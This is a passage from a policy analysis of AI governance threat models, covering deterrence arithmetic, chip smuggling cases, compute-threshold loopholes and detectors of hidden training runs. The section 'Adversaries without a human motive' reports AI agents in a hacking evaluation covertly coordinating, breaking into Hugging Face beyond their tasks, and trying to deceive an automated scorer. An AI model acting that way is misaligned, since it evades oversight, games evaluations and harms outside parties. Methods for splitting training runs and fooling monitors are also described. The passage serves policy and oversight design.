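| V, value of evading | $0.3 million | $60 million |
| C, cost of evading | $2 million | $2 million |
| p, chance of detection | 20% | 20% |
| F, penalty | $10 million | $10 million |
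| C + pF | $4 million | $4 million |
| Better choice for the developer | Comply | Evade |

To deter evasion through fines alone, a regulator would need a penalty above $290 million, because a one-in-five chance of paying $290 million, plus the $2 million cost of evasion, equals the $60 million at stake. Better detection alone can't work, since a developer certain of being caught would still pay only $12 million in all. A faster licence may be the cheapest remedy. If a six-month delay costs $60 million, a one-week delay costs about $2.3 million, which is less than the expected cost of evasion.

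| Aim | Policy tools |
|---|---|
| Lower V | Faster licences; a lawful substitute for the forbidden item; chips that stop working without a current licence |
| Raise C | Signed firmware; hardened chips; identity checks on cloud customers |
| Raise p | Inspections; chip registries; monitoring of power use; location checks; rewards for informants |
| Raise F | Fines; prison; confiscation; loss of access to chips or markets |

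Of these tools, Ansari rates physical inspection and coarse power monitoring as deployable now, and chip registries and customer identity checks as near-term. Chips that need a current licence still require research and development. In one such design, which Ansari takes from a RAND study, a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, so a smuggler would have little of value to sell.

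One policy can also both deter and encourage evasion. An export ban raises F by adding penalties, but it raises V too, because a chip that nobody can lawfully buy sells at a premium. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the rival country's own chip development, while very lenient ones let circumvention persist.

The inequality treats the adversary as one calculating person, but few organisations behave like that. A salesman on commission may profit from a shipment that costs his employer far more than he earns, so the salesman and the employer need separate calculations. Deterrence depends on the adversary's own estimate of p, so a secret detector doesn't deter people who haven't heard of it. A shell company with no assets can ignore a large fine. Some people will comply at a loss because they think the rule is right.

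Drafters will rarely know V well enough to predict what one firm will do, but they can usually tell whether V is closer to a filing fee or to a year's revenue. That may be enough to show that a proposed fine is far too small.

### Sorting adversaries by attitude

The full CNAS report of 2024 distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they mind discovery. O'Gara and colleagues reproduce its definitions:

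- In minimally adversarial contexts, attackers "do not spend much on attacks" and are very averse to discovery.
- In covertly adversarial contexts, they will spend substantial resources "but still want to avoid being caught doing so".
- In openly adversarial contexts, they will spend very significant resources and are "indifferent to this being discovered".

A cloud company with large government contracts is probably in the first setting when it faces a reporting rule, because even a small chance of losing those contracts outweighs the paperwork it would save. A state secretly breaking a treaty is in the second setting as long as it minds being caught. It will accept a high C, but pF still restrains it. In the third setting, the penalty no longer matters to the adversary, so the test becomes V > C, and the adversary can be stopped only if the attack is too difficult or the gain too small.

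In the CNAS scheme, adversaries who spend more also care less about being discovered, which leaves out those who have little money and don't care who finds out. These might include a bankrupt start-up selling its chips or a hobbyist in a country with no relevant law. The threat of an inspection would deter very few of them, but a modest technical barrier would stop many.

CNAS proposes introducing chip controls in stages, starting with the easier settings. Export licences could vary with the destination and the chip's security features. Before anyone relied on those features in a harder setting, such as exports of controlled chips to China, the government would run red-team exercises and offer a public prize for finding weaknesses.

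### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware

The setting determines how much protection a chip needs against physical interference. O'Gara and colleagues define four kinds:

| Kind | What it does | Term it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | Makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker | C, for every relevant attacker |
| Tamper-resistant | Puts tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers | C, for some of them |
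| Tamper-evident | Prevents nothing, but lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply | p |
| Tamper-respondent | Reacts to tampering, for example by deleting keys | V |

The first definition only makes sense with a threat model. The same chip could be tamper-proof if the relevant attackers are all commercial firms, but only tamper-resistant if they include a state. A bill that requires "tamper-proof chips" without naming the attackers lets whoever certifies the chips decide which attackers to consider.

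Tamper-evident hardware works only if someone is allowed to inspect it and someone imposes a penalty when the inspector finds damage. CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible, and regards full tamper-proofing as a way to reduce the need for inspections.

Nobody has yet shown that the stronger kind works for AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. It also describes an engineering conflict, because AI chips need powerful cooling and very fast connections to one another, and both have to pass through any protective enclosure. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years of concentrated work.

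False alarms are a further problem because AI companies use so many chips at once. If each chip's enclosure raised one false alarm every ten years on average, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have 2,000 a year, or five or six a day. If every alarm deleted a chip's keys, the safeguard would keep interrupting honest users. O'Gara and colleagues also note that the microscopes and ion beams used to attack chips are getting cheaper, so C will probably fall below the designer's original estimate during the chip's life.

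### Where detection brings no penalty

Ansari's standard is that safeguards should make evasion more expensive than compliance for commercial and non-state actors, and ensure that tampering by a state leaves evidence. Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle meet this standard for commercial actors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already checks in some form that its firmware has a valid signature. However, the same RAND study found that these features don't protect the chip's operation from physical attack.

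Well-resourced non-state actors could also use side-channel analysis and fault injection. Ansari doubts that one published design, with about 40,000 transistors in each security block, has room for the necessary defences.

Whether evasion costs more than compliance also depends on the rule. A developer that only has to fill in a form can comply with a few days of staff time, but a company banned from buying the chips has to do without them, which may put it out of business. The same hardened chip could therefore meet Ansari's standard under a reporting duty and fail it under a ban.

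For states, Ansari takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Its inspectors check that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons. If a state that has signed an AI treaty attacks its own chips, the attack should leave traces that inspectors can find later. They might look for physical damage, cut open a sample chip or compare the chips on site with a registry.

Suppose a state would gain $2 billion from tampering, the work would cost $50 million, and inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding the traces. If the other signatories would respond with sanctions worth $5 billion, the expected cost of tampering is $4.55 billion, and the state has good reason to comply. If they would do nothing, tampering costs only the $50 million, and raising the chance of detection to 100% would make no difference because detection carries no penalty.

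The penalty could be missing because the other signatories depend on the cheating state's trade or are cheating themselves. The state may also expect to gain so much from a few months of unrestricted training that later sanctions seem tolerable. If chips are smuggled, the government of the destination country may want them there and never let an inspector in, in which case both p and F are close to zero. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect security processors to offer their most distinctive advantages in international governance, which is also where penalties are hardest to guarantee.

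Well-resourced non-state actors can also escape penalties. Ansari describes them as working in permissive jurisdictions, where they may have little to fear from the law. The safeguards would then have to make evasion unprofitable through C alone, on the hardware that Ansari considers most exposed to these actors.

Evidence can still be useful when no penalty follows automatically. Other signatories could use it to justify leaving the agreement, withholding further chips or strengthening their own defences. These responses act as penalties if the cheating state would dislike them, but they deter cheating only if the state expects them beforehand. A treaty that relies on tamper-evident chips therefore needs to establish who will respond to a broken seal, and how.

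Ansari's standard for states is reasonable for a treaty with inspectors on site and signatories willing to act on the inspectors' findings. For chips in a country that refuses inspections, drafters have to rely on hardening, which raises C, and on licences that expire, which lower V. Expiring licences are politically difficult. Ansari warns that many countries would reject chips that a foreign authority could disable remotely, because this would give the few chip-producing states power over everyone else.

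### What chip smugglers stand to gain

US export controls on AI chips provide the best evidence of how people respond when V is large. Gregory Allen wrote in testimony to the US House science committee that there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024.

The United States tightened its chip controls in October 2023. Freight brokers already knew how to send a crate to China through a third country, so new skills are unlikely to explain the change in smuggling. The tighter rules made a crate of chips more valuable, although growing demand for AI would have done so too. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, attributes the smuggling to both the controls and the demand.

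CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Part of the evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where the researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called these data patchy and likely unreliable.

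Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a later, higher estimate. It concludes with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. The two estimates use different units and periods, so the difference between them doesn't measure how fast smuggling grew.

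Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found evidence of nearly 300,000 of these H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations. The rest of its median estimate allows for undetected smuggling. In September 2026, its *Geopolitics of AI* added evidence from customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though two countries' trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons.

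In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. One of them, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and Super Micro is not a defendant.

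In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that one order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million, and that he could face more than 20 years in prison. Prosecutors say he sent the servers through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* adds that the alleged buyers included the Chinese government, and that prosecutors in Taiwan had indicted nine people over other Nvidia chips the month before.

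Nvidia responded to Lui's arrest by calling smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically". In terms of the inequality, the company claims that V is less than C + pF. It has an obvious interest in saying so, and if Epoch AI's estimate is even roughly right, many people have judged otherwise. Court records can't settle the question, because they cover only the smugglers whom investigators found, and people who considered smuggling but decided against it leave no record.

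Buyers in China are also largely out of reach of US courts. Harsher prison sentences for American brokers affect those buyers mainly by raising the price, because brokers will want more money for taking the risk.

Suppose a shipment costs $10 million on the lawful market and is worth $15 million to the buyer. If the broker would pay $20 million to avoid prison and expects a 5% chance of detection, he will want at least $1 million for the risk. The price is then $11 million plus his expenses, and the sale goes ahead. Doubling the penalty adds only another $1 million. Ignoring expenses, the chance of detection would have to reach 25% before the price rose to $15 million. A fivefold increase is possible for a 5% chance of detection but not for the severity of a 20-year sentence.

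The number of inspections is a poor guide to the chance of detection. According to the indictment, Sun helped stage dummy servers in December 2025 and made false statements to a US official who had come to inspect the real ones, which were already in China. Allen's testimony describes smugglers who copied the serial numbers of diverted servers onto other machines before an inspection. If officials inspect 30% of shipments but miss four out of five diversions because of such tricks, p is only 6%.

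The profits suggest that smugglers can afford these tricks. Allen cites 2024 interviews by The Information, a technology news site, with participants in eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. Demand hasn't limited smuggling either. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* describes Chinese firms' plans to install more than 115,000 chips that they couldn't buy without US licences.

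Some buyers may be able to avoid smuggling. In November 2026, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported on a CBS News investigation into American companies with Chinese owners, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in Southeast Asia. This alone doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. A lawful lease would give its user computing power without the risk of a penalty, so a drafter who only increases the sentences for smuggling should expect more buyers to lease instead.

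### Adversaries without a human motive

Unlike smugglers, an AI system that works to defeat a safeguard may not be motivated by money or deterred by prison. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

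According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI initially said the agents were trying to steal the test solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding how the automated scorer worked, rather than by stealing answer keys.

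The agents already had a way to produce the expected answers. Many had received tasks that an unintended flaw made impossible to complete properly. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for a way to deceive it. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never implemented that check.

A defender who expected the agents to steal answers would have locked up the answer keys, and the agents would still have had a reason to attack. The inequality can describe their behaviour only if its terms refer to things that influenced them. V was a passing score, and the penalty they tried to avoid was disqualification. They recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined in anyway. Some also risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others, which a separate calculation for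 each agent would not predict.

METR's finding is tentative because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied for much of the reading on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning also may not fully reveal what caused its behaviour. The week after OpenAI first reported the break-in, and before publishing these findings, METR called for investigations into the "motives" behind such incidents and into how training and deployment produced them.

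The motive entry in a threat model for an AI agent should cover what the agent's training and instructions reward and which outcomes it tends to avoid. Fines and prison sentences affect the people who run the agent, so they make an attack less likely only if those people respond by changing the agent's training, task or access.

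## Proposals that assume honest or compliant actors

A drafter who leaves the motive entry of a threat model blank has usually made the honest-actor assumption without noticing. This is the assumption that the people and companies bound by a rule will report truthfully and won't try to evade it. Drafts tend not to state it, so colleagues who review them have no explicit claim to challenge.

### Three strengths of the assumption

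Rules differ in how much they depend on a developer's good behaviour. Some depend only on the developer reporting true figures. Others also depend on the developer hiding nothing, or even caring about the rule's purpose.

| What the drafter takes for granted | How a developer could disappoint |
|---|---|
| Truthful reports: the declared figures and incidents are the real ones | It declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 3 × 10^25 |
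| No special effort to evade: nobody rearranges work to keep it out of sight | It divides the run among several cloud accounts so that no provider sees the total |
| Respect for the purpose: nobody stops at what the text demands | It trains a large model, keeps it in-house and sells a smaller one derived from it that falls below the threshold |

The developer in the last row doesn't lie or hide anything, so heavier penalties for false statements won't affect it. An inspector with full access to its records would find nothing wrong with them.

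Relying on cooperation can also be a deliberate choice. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers. No statute obliges developers to take part, and everyone involved knows they could withdraw. Ansari objects that the UK approach doesn't settle how officials would verify compliance if a developer began to contest it. In a threat model, a choice like this belongs in the out-of-scope row, in words such as "this duty will not catch a developer that falsifies its records". A minister can then accept or reject that limit, but if the row is blank, the minister may believe that the duty covers everyone.

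### Thresholds that developers measure themselves

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but the new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Both relied on developers to count their own computation. According to Ansari, as of April 2026 the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of checking that the figures were accurate or that developers had declared every relevant run.

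Supporters of compute thresholds favor them partly because outsiders could verify the number, an argument that *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) repeats. But even honest developers need to know what to count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that existing measures miss some computation that affects a model's performance, such as generating artificial training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 4 × 10^24 to generate the data. Unless the regulator has settled whether generating data counts, the developer can truthfully report either 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a 10^25 threshold, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

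The American order also required reporting of computing clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking, and this duty might have served as a check. But a cluster a little below that threshold, at 9 × 10^19 operations per second, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 32 days running at 40% of capacity. A developer willing to keep quiet about a reportable run could therefore have completed it on a cluster that nobody had to report.

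*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) concedes that training compute is an imprecise guide to harm and recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that thresholds are crude, because a crude filter still works if it misses models at random. But if developers know the threshold and can avoid it, the misses will be concentrated among those with the most to hide.

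### Four ways to stay below the line

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that improve a model without adding much to the compute a regulator counts. The table applies the paper's estimates to a model that would need 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated saving | Training compute for the example |
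|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains a finished model further on selected data | None, but the rule may not count it | Depends on the rule |
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one | Up to about 10 times | As little as 3 × 10^24 |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | 20–76% | 7.2 × 10^24 to 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Extra inference | Spends more computation on each answer | About 100 times | About 3 × 10^23 |

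Pistillo and Villalobos warn that these estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. The estimates are therefore rough, but three of the techniques could bring the example under the EU's threshold even if the true savings were somewhat smaller.

The American order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer could have trained a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, added 1.5 × 10^25 of fine-tuning, and argued that it had stayed below the threshold. The EU avoided much of this problem by writing "cumulative" into its definition. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the US count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because the available data show a statistically significant improvement of about 2% from 14.4% upwards. Their proposal needs a threat model too, because if regulators assessed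 each round of fine-tuning separately, a developer could run five rounds of 14%, adding 70% in total, without any of them counting.

The best-known form of model reuse is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never deploys it, and sells a student that falls below it. The AI Act may not cover the teacher at all. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

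The total cost of extra inference depends on how many answers someone needs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the improved answer costs between $1 and $10. A company that answers a billion questions a year would pay at least $1 billion, so it would have little reason to do this just to avoid paperwork. Someone who needs a thousand excellent answers about how to attack a power grid would pay no more than $10,000.

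Developers distil models because small ones are cheaper to run, and they buy extra inference because it gives better answers, so none of this proves that they are cheating. But a rule about dangerous capabilities fails if the capable model falls outside it, so the drafter has to close the gap whatever the motive. The AI Act offers one way to do this. It lets the Commission classify a model as high-impact by decision or with the help of benchmarks, which works as long as the Commission knows the model exists.

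### Splitting a run

BLOOM, an openly published language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Ansari cites a RAND analysis noting that a developer could in theory have presented that training as 58 separate runs of 10^22 FLOP. Under a law that counts cumulative compute, the developer's obligations would stay the same, but splitting the training would remove the evidence that they apply. Someone would have to notice that the 58 runs produced one model, and only the developer is certain to know that.

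Bank customers sometimes break a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report, which is called structuring. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) describe three ways AI developers could similarly avoid reporting a large training run. A developer can split the training into pieces and run them one after another, passing the half-trained weights along. It can run the pieces at the same time with different providers, exchanging updates. Or it can disguise training as something else, such as a weather simulation. Seferis and Fist consider the first method the most straightforward and economical, since only the logistics change.

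The optimism in the paper's title depends on five conditions. It assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that those companies record basic measurements of every job, know who their customers are, and share reports on large jobs with one another or with a central body. It also assumes that the developer wants its model within about 18 months. Given that deadline, a sensible target for the defence is to delay secret training rather than make it impossible. If the work takes three years or more, the model will be out of date when it is finished.

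Seferis and Fist acknowledge that report sharing exists only in part and that the main obstacle is political, because the US, the EU and China would have to coordinate. Without report sharing, identity checks lose much of their value. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies verify their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, under requirements "resilient against efforts to evade detection". In one version, providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at a set fraction of the legal threshold. If that fraction is half and a customer splits a job that just reaches the threshold equally among four providers, each provider sees only a quarter of the threshold amount and can comply fully with the rule without issuing a warning.

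A scheme with shared reports still relies on the cloud company's honesty. Some of the largest cloud companies have invested in AI developers or train frontier models themselves, so a drafter can't assume they are disinterested. Developers that own their data centres have no outside provider to report on them.

Policy writers who expect cheating can also miss a method of evasion. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* reviews a draft international agreement that would require registration of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The reviewer, an outsider who looked only for ways around the text, praises the draft as thorough and finds that it closes many gaps, but concludes that its definition of a cluster does not adequately address one kind of evader.

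### Telling training from other work

Regulators could rely less on declarations if they could recognise AI training from the outside. An early classifier identified it with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but the people running the computing jobs weren't trying to evade detection. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

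Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reported such a test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They trained a classifier on readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature and memory use, none of which reveal the customer's code or data. Then, over five rounds, they alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and improving the classifier. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest disguises, which it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

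The average looks good partly because most of the runs were easy. Suppose a cloud company hosts 10,000 ordinary jobs and ten disguised training runs. At the false-alarm rate of about 3% that Rahman and Tajdari report, the company would wrongly flag about 300 ordinary jobs. At the low end of the range for disguised work, it would catch about four of the ten training runs. The company could cut false alarms by ignoring small jobs, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of work spread over several chips. But ignoring small jobs would give evaders another reason to split large ones. The experiments also used at most eight chips at a time, whereas frontier training uses thousands.

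A proposal also assumes honesty when it trusts readings that the monitored party could alter. A customer who rents chips can't alter the readings, but the owner of a data centre might. Rahman and Tajdari therefore specify that in the owner's case the chips need hardware that stops anyone from switching off or faking the readings. A drafter who cites the 98.2% figure without that condition is again assuming that the owner is honest.

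A meter on the building's power supply doesn't depend on the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and found that it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They then tested eight ways of hiding training. The most effective hid it in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of those runs.

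Hiding also forced the operator to use 93–267% more computation to reach the same result in small-scale training. If that held for a run with a $100 million computing bill, the bill would rise to between $193 million and $367 million. Nobody has shown that it holds at that scale, and simulated power readings are cleaner than real ones. Still, with a meter of this sort, a regulator doesn't have to rely on the developer's promise and can compare the added cost of hiding with what the developer would gain from it.

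### What the current rules take on trust

Until August 2026, the EU depended largely on developers' goodwill for access to the most advanced models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access. On 2 August, the Commission's AI Office gained powers over general-purpose models that let it demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

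The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks about compliance, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. An official can discover that a summary is missing by looking for it, but an inaccurate answer is harder to find. The law provides fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies, though the office has to know enough to recognise them.

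The Commission has begun to collect its own evidence. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report, mentions 38 additional staff, the right to interview company employees and a confidential channel for whistleblowers. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments for testing models, so that it does not rely only on what the companies tell it.

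The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were the first real test of incident reporting. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked the full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she adds that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. On 6 November her office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

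Even an honest developer can report only the incidents it knows about. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. A report filed before that search could have omitted these cases in good faith. A rule that requires developers to report incidents should therefore also require them to look for incidents.

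It is also unclear whether the Act applies to these incidents. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists think the exemption for testing covers the incidents, while a Commission official holds that the Act can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. As of October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

American states have taken a similar approach, with fewer ways to check compliance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. It counts fine-tuning and later modifications towards its compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which addresses one of the four loopholes. It also penalises false statements and protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies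 on published safety protocols and incident reports from developers.

Illinois also requires an audit, so someone other than the developer checks the developer's work. How much this helps depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether the auditor sees the original records or only the developer's summary. An auditor who checks the developer's arithmetic but accepts its list of training runs will not find a run missing from that list.

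In September 2026, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Because it openly relies on cooperation, the fair criticism concerns what happens when cooperation ends.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) offer a way to compare such arrangements in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They interviewed experts and studied seven American regimes that enforce security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They rate government-enforced standards high for security and likely compliance, but expect them to burden industry heavily. They rate self-regulation with government help low for security and compliance, but expect a light burden. These ratings are judgements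 about protecting AI systems from theft and misuse, but the trade-off is real, and a government that doubts the danger could sensibly choose self-regulation with government help.

### The case for assuming good faith

A rule designed to catch cheats can do more harm than the cheating would. Honest developers pay for the inspections, and regulators spend their time on false alarms. There is also evidence that treating people with suspicion makes them behave worse.

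Taxes show how far a government can rely on people's own declarations. The US Internal Revenue Service estimated in *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2022) that Americans paid about 85% of the tax they owed for 2014–2016 voluntarily and on time. Misreporting varied greatly depending on how much the agency could learn from third parties.

| What the tax authority receives from others | Typical income | Share misreported |
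|---|---|---|
| A full report, with tax already withheld | Wages | 1% |
| A full report, nothing withheld | Interest, pensions | 6% |
| A partial report | Capital gains | 15% |
| Little or nothing | Small-business profits | 55% |

Much of the employees' compliance in the table seems to come from their employers also reporting their income, rather than from employees being more honest than shopkeepers. In a Danish experiment by Kleven and colleagues, *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), auditors examined a large random sample of taxpayers. They found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had reported, and substantial evasion on income that people declared themselves.

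Developers currently report their own compute use with little outside verification, much as a shopkeeper reports profit. Cloud bills, chip sales and electricity meter readings could provide an independent check, as an employer's report does for wages. The comparison isn't exact. AI developers are few, closely watched and dependent on their reputations, so regulators shouldn't expect them to misreport at the 55% rate. Still, the comparison suggests that a regulator can trust a developer's figure once someone else holds the same number.

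The best-known evidence that penalties can backfire comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Gneezy and Rustichini. They observed ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a small fine for parents who came ten or more minutes late. Lateness rose over the following weeks to almost twice its earlier level, while the four centres without a fine saw no such rise. When the six centres abolished the fine, lateness stayed high. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about making teachers wait, but the fine made them feel they were paying for a service.

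Frey generalised the worry in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997). The philosopher David Hume had advised people who design governments to suppose every man a knave. Frey argued that citizens see laws written on that assumption as a sign that the state distrusts them, and become less willing to do the right thing unprompted. He pointed to Switzerland, where tax evasion was lower in cantons that gave citizens more direct say in government. Cantons differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

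*The Moral Economy* (2016), by Samuel Bowles, describes cases in which penalties made behavior worse. In one, Boston's fire department replaced unlimited sick leave with a limit of 15 days and docked the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Sick calls on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold from the year before. Bowles argues that people respond to the message a penalty sends as well as to the penalty itself, so penalties can still strengthen good conduct when people see them as fair and public-spirited.

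It is unclear how much of this applies to AI companies. Parents and firefighters act for themselves, while a company facing a $60 million delay consults its lawyers and investors. The Haifa fine was also tiny, and nobody has shown that a very large one would have made more parents late. But companies employ people, and the quality of an incident report depends on the engineer who decides whether something odd is worth writing down. If every report exposes the company to punishment, its lawyers will take over writing them, and the reports will contain less. American aviation regulators address this by waiving penalties for many inadvertent violations that pilots promptly report to a confidential system. A poorly designed penalty could discourage conduct like Anthropic's search of its own test records.

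In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite propose combining trust and force in a pyramid of enforcement. At the base, the regulator persuades and advises. If that fails, it issues a warning, and then moves up through civil and criminal penalties to suspending or revoking the company's licence. Most cases should end near the base, because the company knows that harsher penalties would follow. When the company starts to cooperate again, the regulator moves back down.

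The EU's powers roughly form a pyramid of escalating measures. Virkkunen told ECO that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations can follow. Fines come later, and in extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the market. Companies that answer fully need never face the stronger measures. The first step is the weak point, because a regulator can't respond to evasion it hasn't noticed. Escalation also assumes that the regulator will get another chance to act, so it suits a late report much better than a single act that does irreversible damage.

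The evidence on crowding out is compatible with the tax evidence, because the former is mostly about penalties and signs of distrust, while the latter is about routine reporting. Employees don't feel accused when their employer reports their wages, because it happens to everybody. If every large data centre had a power meter and every cloud company reported large jobs, no developer would have reason to feel singled out. Regulators could then be generous with warnings and slow to punish, as Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, without relying only on what developers tell them.

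### When the assumption is sound

Trusting the regulated party is reasonable when most of the following hold:

- Evasion would gain it little compared with what it would cost and risk, as in CNAS's minimally adversarial setting.
- Somebody with different interests holds the same information, or could obtain it cheaply.
- The party knows the facts that it has to report, or has a duty to find them out.
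- A company that does only what the text says would still give the regulator what it needs.
- The regulator would learn of a failure in time to respond, and could survive the first one.

A duty to publish a safety framework meets nearly all of these. Anyone can see whether the document exists, publishing it costs little, and a missing one does no immediate harm. The EU's compute threshold does less well. The information often exists in billing records, but the AI Office doesn't routinely receive it, and the distilled student shows that a company can obey the text without serving its purpose. A ban on training above a certain size would fail most of them. The gain from evasion could be enormous, and by the time anyone discovered the model, its developer might already have copied it elsewhere.

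The drafter should write down the assumption even where it holds, with a reason and a date for checking it. For a reporting threshold, the drafter might write: "We will rely on developers' own figures for two years, because reporting costs developers little and false statements carry a penalty. We do not expect to catch a developer that hides a run. If we learn of an undeclared run from cloud records or a whistleblower, we will require independent metering."

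## A worked example: checking where exported AI chips are

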